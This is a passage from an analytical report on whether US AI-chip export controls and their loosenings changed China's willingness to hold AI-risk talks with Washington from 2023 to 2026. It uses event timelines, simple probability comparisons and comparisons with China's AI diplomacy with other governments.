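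This was almost certainly not a reply to the previous day's rule. Governments don't usually write a president's keynote proposal overnight, and China had been living with the original controls for a year. If Chinese officials did have the new rule in mind when they drafted that sentence, they would have known about it from the American warnings in September. So we can learn almost nothing about the rule's effect from the one-day gap. The Initiative does show that Beijing could object to the controls and propose safety measures in the same document.

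China's next decision, to attend the Bletchley Park summit, is better evidence because it came after the rule. Chen and Goh, reporting for Reuters on Monday 30 October, wrote that China had accepted Britain's invitation the week before. LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) reports that Britain's deputy prime minister confirmed the acceptance on the 26th. China therefore accepted six to nine days after the tightening, when it could have refused with few consequences. But the invitation came from Britain, which hadn't issued the rule. Chen and Goh describe the acceptance as a sign of thawing ties between Beijing and London, following a visit by the British foreign secretary in August.

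On 1 November Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, shared the stage at the opening session of the UK AI Safety Summit with US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department had issued the chip rule 15 days earlier. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) describes an appearance of harmony between the two countries' officials. Britain had first invited Xi, so China sent a more junior representative than Britain had sought. But one of Chen and Goh's sources said that representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent would go with Wu, and a suspicious government might have kept such people at home.

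China signed the Bletchley Declaration but the next day did not back an agreement on testing AI models, according to Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. This fits the argument from suspicion, though the Chinese technology ministry wouldn't explain the decision. China also had a separate reason not to back the agreement, because Britain had described the second day as a meeting of "like-minded" governments and didn't acknowledge that China was there.

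Biden and Xi then met in California on 15 November and affirmed the need for government talks on AI. The chip restrictions took effect the following day. China had thus passed up two clear opportunities to refuse AI diplomacy within a month of the rule's announcement, which weakens the claim that Beijing retaliates by withholding talks. The outcome fits the relationship view well, since military talks and drug cooperation resumed at the same summit. It also fits the view that China's own priorities decide whether it engages, because the Initiative was a Chinese project.

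### November and December 2024

A year later, the diplomacy came before the new controls. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on their statement about human control of nuclear weapons. On 2 December, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, and blacklisted 140 entities. On 3 December, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons.

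The nuclear statement came 16 days before the rule, so the rule can't have caused it. But the statement shows that two years of controls hadn't stopped Beijing from agreeing to something on AI. Washington may also have waited for the Lima meeting before issuing the rule. If so, the AI diplomacy affected when the chip rule was issued, the reverse of the effect we are looking for.

China retaliated on 3 December with a ban on three metals. Beijing had probably prepared the ban in advance, since a government is unlikely to design one in a day. It chose to hurt American manufacturers and left the nuclear statement alone. Beijing might have withheld AI talks if it had been able to, but no AI meeting was scheduled and Biden had only seven weeks left in office.

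China's next opportunity to engage was the Paris AI summit, where it signed the joint statement on 11 February 2025, 71 days after the December rule and 29 days after the AI Diffusion Rule. This is slight evidence against the view that controls discouraged China from engaging. It is little evidence of whether China was willing to deal with the United States, which refused to sign the statement.

### November 2026

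The rule on remote access to chips had the most provocative timing of the three. Washington issued it on Monday 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), although the BIS press release is dated 15 November. The immediate cause seems to have been a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

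Oddly, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. As Treasury secretary and lead negotiator with China, Bessent had strong reasons to want the summit to succeed, and he presumably judged that it would go ahead despite the rule.

China's commerce ministry protested on the 17th, but Xi still met Trump at the airport on the 18th, which according to Ng he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. They talked for an hour on the 19th. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It includes his warning to Trump about Taiwan but doesn't mention chips.

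It is harder to establish what the presidents agreed on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence but not its definition. The Chinese account does not mention the guardrails. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua mentions human control only in general terms. A week later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

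The rule didn't drive China away from the meeting or take AI off the agenda. It may have limited what the meeting produced, because September's summit had created an incident channel and Shenzhen produced nothing as definite. But Trump was at least as responsible for that. He warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The meeting also produced little on trade. American officials had said before the trip that there would be no tariff agreements, and an hour at a regional summit left less time to agree on anything than the three days Xi had spent in Washington.

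Xi's position barely changed. He had used the phrase "under human control" at the White House on 24 September, before the rule, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), and the 2023 Initiative contains nearly the same sentence. We would expect him to repeat a three-year-old position if China's own priorities determine its engagement. The evidence also fits the view that engagement depends on the US-China relationship, because the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January and Beijing had good reason to keep Trump friendly until then. There is no sign that the new pressure made China offer more.

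### Why short gaps mislead

All three sequences seem to show that tightening does little harm. There are several reasons to be cautious about that conclusion.

Governments plan summits long in advance. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, published on 1 July, four and a half months before the remote-access rule, Patrick (2026) was already describing a November meeting in Shenzhen and a December one in Miami. Xi was hosting the 2026 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and a quarrel with his most important guest would have been embarrassing. His warm welcome shows only that Beijing's annoyance at the rule didn't outweigh its wish to avoid spoiling the summit. A rule could make China considerably less willing to discuss AI without annoying it enough to spoil a summit.

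If Beijing expects a rule, comparing its behavior just before and after publication will miss part of the rule's effect. Suppose Beijing's willingness to engage is 60 on some scale, falls to 50 when American officials warn it about a coming rule, and falls to 45 when the rule comes out. Comparing the day before publication with the day after would show a drop of 5, when the true drop is 15. This clearly could have happened in 2023. It is less clear whether it happened with the 2026 rule, because the scandal may have brought that rule forward. Still, the rule's subject can hardly have surprised Beijing, since BIS had asked for public comments on the risks of cloud computing providers in October 2023, and a bill to control remote access had already passed the US House of Representatives.

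US officials also choose when to publish controls. Freifeld and Alper's sources said officials wanted to avoid issuing the 2023 rule just before the California summit, in case Xi stayed away. Any rule that wasn't ready by early October would probably have to wait until after the summit. BIS published the rule four weeks before the summit, a little later than planned. In 2026 Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

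If Washington issues new rules only when relations are sturdy, the controls will look less harmful than they are. Suppose relations are fragile half the time, when a new rule would have a 60% chance of stopping AI talks, and sturdy the other half, when it would have a 10% chance. A rule issued on a random date would have a 35% chance of stopping talks, but rules issued only in sturdy periods would stop them 10% of the time. Anyone who takes 10% as the effect of a typical rule will greatly underestimate the risk, and might advise Washington that it can safely issue rules at any time.

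This problem affects the November 2026 rule less. The scandal pushed Washington into publishing the rule a few days before a summit, which it had avoided doing in 2023, and Xi went ahead with the summit anyway. That makes this the best evidence of the three sequences against quick retaliation. The evidence is imperfect because Bessent could probably have held the rule for a week if he had expected Xi to cancel.

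Finally, controls may reduce China's engagement slowly. If they do so by weakening the Chinese officials who favour cooperation, as Triolo suggests, a comparison over a few weeks will miss the effect. The period from December 2024 may show such an effect. Washington tightened controls three times in 19 weeks, with the December rule, the AI Diffusion Rule and the licence requirement for the H20, and the two governments then agreed nothing on AI risk until May 2026. But Trump's initial lack of interest in such talks and the worst of the tariff war fell in the same months, so a period long enough for slow effects to appear also includes other possible causes.

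### Comparing tightenings with random dates

The statistical evidence is weak, as a count shows. The table lists six major tightenings of the controls and the number of days until China next engaged on AI risk, counted in two ways. The narrow count includes only dealings with the United States: the presidents' meetings of November 2023, November 2024 and May, September and November 2026, the Geneva talks of May 2024 and the New York dialogue of September 2026. The wide count adds the declarations China signed at Bletchley and Paris.

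| Tightening | Days to next engagement (narrow) | Days to next engagement (wide) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022, first broad controls | 404 | 390 |
| 17 October 2023, updated chip rule | 29 | 15 |
| 2 December 2024, memory controls | 529 | 71 |
| 13 January 2025, AI Diffusion Rule | 487 | 29 |
| 15 April 2025, H20 licence requirement (date of Nvidia's disclosure) | 395 | 395 |
| 16 November 2026, remote-access rule | 3 | 3 |

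(For the May 2026 summit, these figures use 15 May, when MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported the agreement.)

On the narrow count, engagement followed two of the six tightenings within 60 days. To see whether two is unusual, take every day from 7 October 2022 to 16 November 2026, which is 1,502 days, and check whether an engagement followed within 60 days. One did for 358 of them, or about 24%. Six randomly chosen dates would therefore produce 1.4 successes on average. If the six are independent, the chance of getting two or more is

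1 − 0.76⁶ − 6 × 0.24 × 0.76⁵ ≈ 0.44

Engagement followed the real tightenings slightly more often than it followed random dates, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance 44% of the time. On the wide count, engagement followed three of the six tightenings, compared with 29% of all days, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

Six tightenings are too few to prove much about whether controls reduced engagement. No engagement after any of the six would happen by chance about one time in five (0.76⁶). It would take eleven tightenings in a row without engagement to bring that figure below 5%, the usual threshold in statistics. At the pace since 2022, eleven tightenings would take more than seven years.

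Likelihood ratios also show that the evidence is weak. The result of exactly two out of six is about 2.2 times as probable if controls have no effect as it is if they halve the chance of engagement, from 24% to 12%, which is mild evidence against a large deterrent effect. But the result is only 1.1 times as probable if controls have no effect as it is if they double the chance, so someone who already thought that controls encourage engagement has almost no reason to change their mind.

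These figures also depend on choices that could reasonably have been different. The Paris summit came 71 days after the December 2024 rule, so a 75-day window would add another success to the wide count. If the period starts in October 2023, on the grounds that official AI diplomacy hardly existed before then, the narrow score becomes two out of five, compared with 29% of days. The windows after the December 2024 and January 2025 rules overlap, so the six cases aren't fully independent.

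A more serious problem is that tightenings and presidential meetings both tend to fall late in the year. Four of the six tightenings came between October and December, partly because officials wanted the 2023 rule to mark an anniversary. American and Chinese presidents also tend to meet in November, around the APEC summit, and three of their discussions of AI took place then. A 60-day window beginning on 17 October contains a US–China engagement on AI in three of the five years from 2022 to 2026 (2023, 2024 and 2026), compared with 24% of such windows across all dates. Compared with other autumns, the tightenings no longer look favourable to engagement.

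### What would settle the point

A better test would start after both governments had agreed on the date, agenda and delegates for a dedicated AI meeting. Relations would be calm, with no tariff deadline or Taiwan dispute around that time. Washington would then issue a major chip rule that Beijing hadn't foreseen, for a reason unrelated to China's conduct, such as a court ruling or a smuggling case discovered by accident. It would make clear that it still wanted the meeting.

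If Beijing postponed the meeting and cited the rule, that would be strong evidence that controls reduce engagement, at least for a while, whereas sending the same experts to discuss the same agenda would be strong evidence against a quick effect. A working-level meeting would be a better test than a summit because Beijing could postpone it without much embarrassment. We would learn more from one such case than from the six tightenings above, but we would still need a few repetitions to rule out coincidence.

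The next opportunity to see whether engagement falls will be much harder to interpret. As of 5 December, Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The meeting falls about four weeks after the remote-access rule and less than four weeks before the trade truce expires. AsiaOne expects the presidents to deal with the fate of the truce and the unfinished tariff cuts there. If Xi stayed away, it would be very hard to tell whether chips or tariffs were the reason.

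Uneven progress across subjects would be easier to interpret. If the trade agreements went through but China stalled on the AI incident channel while Washington was still pushing for it, it would be reasonable to suspect chip controls.

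## Whether engagement rose after controls were loosened

If chip controls make China less willing to discuss AI risk, lifting some of them should make it more willing. Three US decisions offer a chance to test this. Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 chip in China again in July 2025, paused a rule on firms owned by blacklisted companies that November, and allowed limited sales of the more powerful H200 in January 2026.

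If engagement rose soon after controls were loosened, and nothing else had changed, that would be good evidence that the controls had been making China less willing to engage. If engagement didn't rise, that would be weaker evidence that they hadn't. The controls may have done lasting damage, for example by weakening the advocates of cooperation inside China, or the loosening may be too small to matter while the rest of the policy stays in place. Both explanations are reasonable, but if someone is always willing to use one of them, no loosening could refute their claim that the controls reduced engagement.

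The other explanations predict different responses to looser controls. If pressure makes China more willing to engage, loosening should make it less willing. If China's willingness depends on the wider US-China relationship, AI talks should follow a loosening only when tariffs and other disputes also ease. If it depends on China's own priorities, loosening should make no visible difference.

| Loosening | What else changed | What followed between the US and China on AI |
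|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025: Nvidia says it can sell the H20 again | Tariffs, rare earths, chip-design software | Xi mentions AI to Trump after 108 days; agreement to talk after 305 |
| 10 November 2025: affiliates rule paused | Tariffs, rare earths, soybeans, fentanyl | Agreement to talk after 186 days |
| 13 January 2026: case-by-case licences for the H200 | Tariff ruling in February, Mythos in April | Agreement to talk after 122 days |

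### The H20 and the tariff war

The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, telling Nvidia that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the restriction would last "for the indefinite future". Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reports that the restriction lasted three months.

The tariff war peaked in the same period. NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025) reports that American tariffs on Chinese goods rose to 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods rose to 125%. Negotiators then met in Geneva in May and London in June to ease the dispute. On 27 June, the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed that China would speed up rare-earth exports and the United States would lift restrictions in return, according to Caixin Global (2025). The United States lifted its restrictions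 on chip-design software on 2 July, according to S&P Global, and Nvidia announced the return of the H20 twelve days later.

American officials openly linked these measures. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of the H20, as quoted by Malay Mail (2025). Bessent called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", although he had told Congress a month earlier that the deal wasn't a quid pro quo.

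No AI talks with Washington followed. China published its AI action plan less than two weeks after Nvidia's announcement, but a 13-point plan must have taken longer than that to prepare. On 15 July, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson still condemned "malicious attempts to blockade and keep down China", according to Export Compliance Daily.

This is only weak evidence against the view that controls suppress engagement. The concession wasn't trivial, since researchers at Fudan University cite potential losses to Nvidia of $8 billion in a single quarter from the restrictions. But it only returned Beijing to its position in March 2025, when Nvidia could sell the H20 and the two governments weren't discussing AI. Lifting the April restriction could at best undo the harm it had done. Beijing had also already traded magnets for the H20, so it had no obvious reason to offer AI talks as well.

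The way Washington made the concession may even have increased Chinese suspicion, because Bessent described a security measure as something to bargain with. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had spent more than 40 years trying to make American export controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded". That would give China a reason to hold out for more concessions.

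### The affiliates rule and the October truce

On 29 September 2025, BIS's affiliates rule extended the Entity List, its export blacklist, to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later, China announced controls on rare earths that would have required licences even for some foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The law firm Pillsbury thinks these controls may have been a response to the affiliates rule and to new blacklistings. Trump then threatened a 100% tariff.

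After negotiations in Kuala Lumpur, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States agreed to suspend the affiliates rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend its October controls for the same period. Trump said American tariffs would fall from 57% to 47%, while Beijing was expected to buy soybeans and crack down on fentanyl trafficking, according to *Trump, Xi reach deal to cut tariffs and boost trade* (Hairsine, 2025). The tariff relief included the end of a 10% tariff linked to fentanyl, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2025). When the pause on the affiliates rule took effect, China's commerce ministry called it an important step in carrying out the Kuala Lumpur consensus, according to *China says U.S. pause on 50% ownership rule is important step* (CGTN, 2025).

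This time there was a hint of movement on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025) quotes Xi as seeing "good potential" for the two countries to work together on AI. He put it in a list with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The ministry's account has no reply from Trump on the subject, and the governments didn't arrange any AI talks. (The comparison of tightenings with random dates leaves Busan out for this reason.)

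Xi's remark could be a response to the affiliates pause, the tariff cut or the pleasure of ending a fight. There is no way to choose between them on this evidence. Let *x* be the effect of a chip loosening on engagement and *y* the effect of a tariff cut. When the two arrive in one deal, all we can observe is

*x* + *y*

If engagement rises by 3 on some scale, the whole rise may be due to chip controls (*x* = 3, *y* = 0), to tariffs (*x* = 0, *y* = 3), or to a mix of the two. More deals that change both wouldn't help separate the effects, because each would give only the same sum, *x* + *y*. Statisticians call this problem collinearity, and solving it requires a case in which one of the two changes without the other.

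Another problem is that the affiliates rule was only partly a chip control. The Entity List also covers aerospace companies and many others, so pausing the rule eased restrictions on plenty of firms that have nothing to do with AI.

### The H200 comes closer to a clean test

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule on 13 January 2026 (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). No tariff cut or rare-earth deal accompanied the rule, so it was a better test of whether chip access by itself makes Beijing more willing to talk.

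But China bought hardly any H200s. On the day of the rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the chip. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but no chips had arrived by the May summit. On 14 July, US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

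Beijing then let in a few H200 chips. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that the government wanted to ease a temporary shortage of computing power for training while still pursuing self-sufficiency. The first deliveries came in August under Chinese import licences, but companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In November Bessent still described a "paucity of orders".

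American and Chinese analysts disagree about why. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* blames Communist Party restrictions on purchases. The Fudan researchers put more weight on the American conditions, and say that accepting the revenue share and the testing could amount to recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. The terms were restrictive. For example, BIS would still refuse by default to license the same chips if they were shipped from other countries, according to the law firm Covington (2026). After the May summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell American technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

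The H200 episode barely tests whether controls reduce engagement by denying China computing power, because China received so few of the chips. It is more informative about whether controls do so by making Beijing suspicious, because an offer could in principle reassure Beijing even if no one bought the chips. This offer seems to have given the Fudan researchers a new grievance. Beijing's refusal also suggests that it wouldn't give up much in AI talks to get chips of this kind, though it might still want chipmaking equipment.

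### Washington wasn't trying to talk

None of the three loosenings was followed within 60 days by an agreement or official talks on AI. Random dates were followed by one or the other 24% of the time, so at that rate three misses in a row would happen 44% of the time (0.76³). If loosening doubled the chance to 48%, three misses would happen 14% of the time (0.52³). Taken at face value, the record therefore favours no effect over a doubling by about three to one.

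That calculation wrongly assumes that Washington was about as interested in AI talks during those windows as at other times. The last of the three windows closed in mid-March 2026. Sullivan said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, published on 11 May, that the Trump team's lack of interest had changed only "in the past few weeks".

Suppose American indifference left talks with only a 2% chance of starting in any window if loosening had no effect, and a 4% chance if it doubled China's willingness. Three windows without talks would then favour no effect by a ratio of only 1.06, which is almost no evidence. China could have become much more willing each time without a meeting taking place. This is the biggest weakness of the reversal test in these three cases, and a larger chip concession in 2025 wouldn't have fixed it.

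We can still look for steps China could take alone, such as proposing a date or publishing an agenda. Xi's one-sentence remark in Busan is about the only possible example.

### The May 2026 agreement

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI. This was four months after the H200 rule, so a supporter of loosening could call it a delayed response. The timing of the licences slightly supports that reading, because The Next Web reports that Washington cleared the ten or so Chinese buyers shortly before the leaders met. But the press had been reporting plans for AI talks since 6 May, so the approvals can't have prompted the plans, though Beijing may have expected the approvals.

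If Beijing was engaging in return for chips, we would expect it to want them, or at least to ask for better ones. Greer said the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls" and that it was up to China whether the H200 purchases went ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). But Trump told reporters first that the subject "didn't come up" and then that it "did come up", as the Fudan researchers note. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that easing the controls was no longer one of Beijing's top priorities, and MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) also saw less urgency.

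Beijing still cared about controls. In the days before the summit, its commerce ministry was attacking the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to tighten limits on chipmaking equipment, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. Beijing agreed to AI talks although it mostly didn't want the one loosening on offer and feared the bill's tighter limits.

The trade truce is a more plausible cause. It gave the two presidents a reason to keep meeting, and Washington was protecting it. According to CSIS, the administration shelved sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone networks, in December 2025 because officials feared they would endanger the trade deal. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) says that trade negotiators had taken over coordinating AI issues because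 they met more often than anyone else. The agreement came six months after the truce, but that gap doesn't seriously weaken the explanation, since Trump's visit was the leaders' first meeting after Busan and he had postponed it repeatedly.

However, the truce explains why there was a summit better than it explains why AI was on the agenda. Leaders can agree on trade without discussing AI, as they largely did in Busan. They also don't seem to have bargained trade against AI in Beijing. Bloomberg Government's *Trump, Xi to Set Up Trade and Investment Boards, China Says* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up boards on trade and investment, but that Trump said he hadn't discussed extending the tariff truce.

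Most of the change since Busan was in Washington. After Mythos appeared, Bessent met leaders of American banks who were alarmed about their vulnerabilities, and he privately advised that the government review new models before release. The White House then began to look for a channel with Beijing. Alarm at new models therefore looks more like a cause of Washington's change of mind than a rival explanation. Mythos frightened people in Beijing too, but Xi had named AI as a subject for cooperation five months before it appeared, when Washington wasn't receptive.

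This account depends a good deal on Sullivan, who has an interest in showing that his successors came late to his policy. Xi's remark in Busan may also have been routine diplomatic language. Even so, the account fits the dates better than a delayed response to the H200 decision does, and it explains why nothing happened in 2025. Most likely, the truce led to the summit, Mythos prompted American interest, and China was already willing enough to agree. The H200 decision may have helped keep relations warm, but there is no sign that Beijing would have refused without it.

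The announcement of the talks fits less neatly with the idea that Washington had become the keener government. Beijing announced them formally, in a foreign ministry statement on 19 May carried by Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS observed at the time that Washington had issued no similar statement, although Bessent had described the plan on television.

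### Pressure from June to October

If China had agreed because the United States loosened controls, new restrictions should have put that agreement at risk. On 31 May, 16 days after the summit, BIS issued guidance that overseas units of Chinese companies needed licences for advanced chips. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls. Trade lawyers cited in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) said the guidance mainly clarified existing rules, so Beijing had lost less than its reaction suggested.

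The next dispute, over models, began after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models and threatened sanctions. China's commerce ministry called this "hegemonic behavior" and promised to defend Chinese interests, but in the same statement it asked for more dialogue on AI (CSET translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). On 22 July both governments were still preparing for talks in September (Li 2026, *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*). The talks took place, and the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

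In October, within a month of Xi's visit to Washington, the United States ordered its civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI. It had also recently sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry demanded that the United States revoke these measures, and said it hoped the United States would "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism" (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

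So the agreement survived five months of pressure. This is further evidence against the idea that Beijing agreed to talks in return for the H200, and against the idea that it retaliates quickly. But only the May guidance concerned chips, and lawyers thought it changed little. The ministry's statements are also compatible with linkage, under which Beijing could stay in the dialogue without accepting burdensome commitments.

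### A concession outside a trade deal

Two cases partly separate the effect of chip controls from that of tariffs. In January 2026, Washington loosened a chip control without cutting tariffs, and no AI talks followed for four months. At the September summit, it agreed to cut tariffs without loosening chip controls, and the two governments announced the incident channel. If nothing else had differed, these cases would suggest that *y* is larger than *x*. But Washington was uninterested in AI talks in January and eager for them by September, which may explain most of the difference.

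A convincing test would hold American interest in engagement constant while the controls changed. Washington would first make a specific standing offer, such as joint testing of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and China would decline or stall. Washington would then ease a control that Beijing cares about, probably one on chipmaking equipment rather than on another second-tier Nvidia chip. It would do this outside any trade deal and ask for nothing in return, perhaps because a court had struck down the rule. If China accepted the joint testing within a few months, with no summit or alarming new model in between, that would be strong evidence that the control had been holding it back. If China bought the equipment but kept stalling, the claim that controls suppress engagement would look doubtful, at least for the controls Washington is likely to ease.

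There has since been a small example of the opposite case, in which China lost access to a chip. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Tariffs did not change, and Xi discussed AI with Trump two days after the announcement. But the announcement came a day after the remote-access rule, and China was already buying very few H200s.

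## Comparisons with other countries, and what statistics can add

If American chip controls have made China less willing to discuss AI risk, it should be more willing to do so with governments that have no such controls. Comparing countries avoids one weakness of comparing China's behavior before and after a rule. A startling new AI model or a Communist Party meeting could change China's interest in AI talks with every country, while an American chip rule should mostly affect its interest in talks with the US.

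### Who else China talks to about AI

Britain, France, Singapore and the European Union have nothing like Washington's restrictions on AI chips, and China has discussed AI officially with all four.

The EU came first, with a digital dialogue in Beijing on 18 September 2023, chaired by Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing and Vera Jourova, a vice-president of the European Commission. It covered AI, data rules and the safety of products sold online, according to *EU-China* (2023), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Voice of America (2023) reported that the two sides were in dispute at the time over an EU investigation into Chinese electric-car subsidies, but this evidently didn't stop Beijing from taking part.

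France and China issued a joint declaration on AI on 6 May 2024, during Xi's state visit and eight days before China's Geneva talks with the United States. The two presidents promised to address the technology's "potential and actual risks", according to Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024). The declaration has ten points, according to Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024).

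Singapore followed on 27 June. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore and China advance cooperation at inaugural Singapore China Digital Policy Dialogue* (2024) describes a meeting in Beijing about commercial data flows and AI governance. The head of China's National Data Administration co-chaired it, which suggests that data mattered at least as much as dangerous models. The ministry's *Singapore and China deepen exchange in digital economy* (2025) records a second round in Chongqing in September 2025.

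Britain's dialogue with China, on 20 May 2025, was the only one of these meetings devoted entirely to AI. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organisation Concordia AI, calls it the first AI dialogue between the two governments.

| Partner | Official AI talks and joint declarations since October 2022 |
|---|---|
| United States | Geneva dialogue (May 2024); statement on nuclear weapons (Nov. 2024); New York dialogue (Sept. 2026) |
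| Singapore | Digital policy dialogues (June 2024, Sept. 2025) |
| United Kingdom | AI dialogue (May 2025) |
| France | Joint declaration (May 2024) |
| European Union | Digital dialogue (Sept. 2023) |

(The table may leave out one British meeting. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) describes a dialogue in Beijing on 20 May 2026 with the same chairs and almost the same outcome as the 2025 one. It could be a second round or the first one with the wrong year.)

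By this count, China has engaged with Washington at least as much as with any of the others, which counts against the view that the controls drove Beijing away from American talks altogether. But American companies build most of the leading models, so Beijing would have more to discuss with Washington than with Singapore under any chip policy. We can't tell from the number of meetings whether there would have been more than three without the controls.

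China put different foreign ministry departments in charge of its AI talks with the US and Britain. The department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side at the US talks in Geneva, instead of the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The arms control department led the Chinese side at the British talks, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Beijing seems to have treated the American talks as a matter of US-China relations and the British ones more as a matter of technology.

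We would expect this if chip controls had made China suspicious of American safety talk, but also if they hadn't, because no other relationship matters as much to Beijing. Geopolitechs compares the Geneva talks to earlier climate dialogues that also served to steady relations. The difference in staffing was also smaller than it looks, because the same four agencies, responsible for economic planning, science, industry and the internet, supported the lead department both times.

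There is also no sign that China told the British more. The Chinese summary of the 2025 meeting mentions a UN digital agreement and help for developing countries but not model testing, and Britain had published no account of its own when AI Safety in China covered the meeting. Days earlier, the Chinese ambassador in London had called for risk testing while complaining that "some in the UK" were stretching the idea of national security too far, a complaint Beijing also makes to Washington.

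The wider relationship alone could explain Britain's AI dialogue with China. In January 2025, the two countries held their first economic and financial dialogue for nearly six years, according to ABC News' *China and UK restart economic and financial talks after 6-year hiatus*. AI talks followed four months later. In June 2026, the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, offered more cooperation on AI alongside trade, finance, energy and climate change, CGTN (2026) reported.

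### At the United Nations and the AI summits

At the UN, China has concentrated on helping poorer countries use AI. Lingua Sinica's *AI Engagement Activity*, a catalogue of Chinese diplomacy, records that the General Assembly passed a Chinese resolution on the subject by consensus in July 2024, co-sponsored by 143 states. In September Wang Yi announced an action plan covering five areas, including AI safety and control. China and Zambia then set up a "Group of Friends" for this work. More than 80 countries were represented at its first meeting, in New York on 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted memory chips and the same day Beijing banned metal exports to the United States. The chip rule didn't cause the meeting, since Wang had proposed the group ten weeks earlier, and it didn't disrupt the meeting.

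China has also accepted UN bodies that deal more directly with risk. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus on the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The dialogue first met in Geneva in the summer of 2026, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) says the UN convened all 193 member states for it. A consensus among 193 governments is weak evidence of how keen China was.

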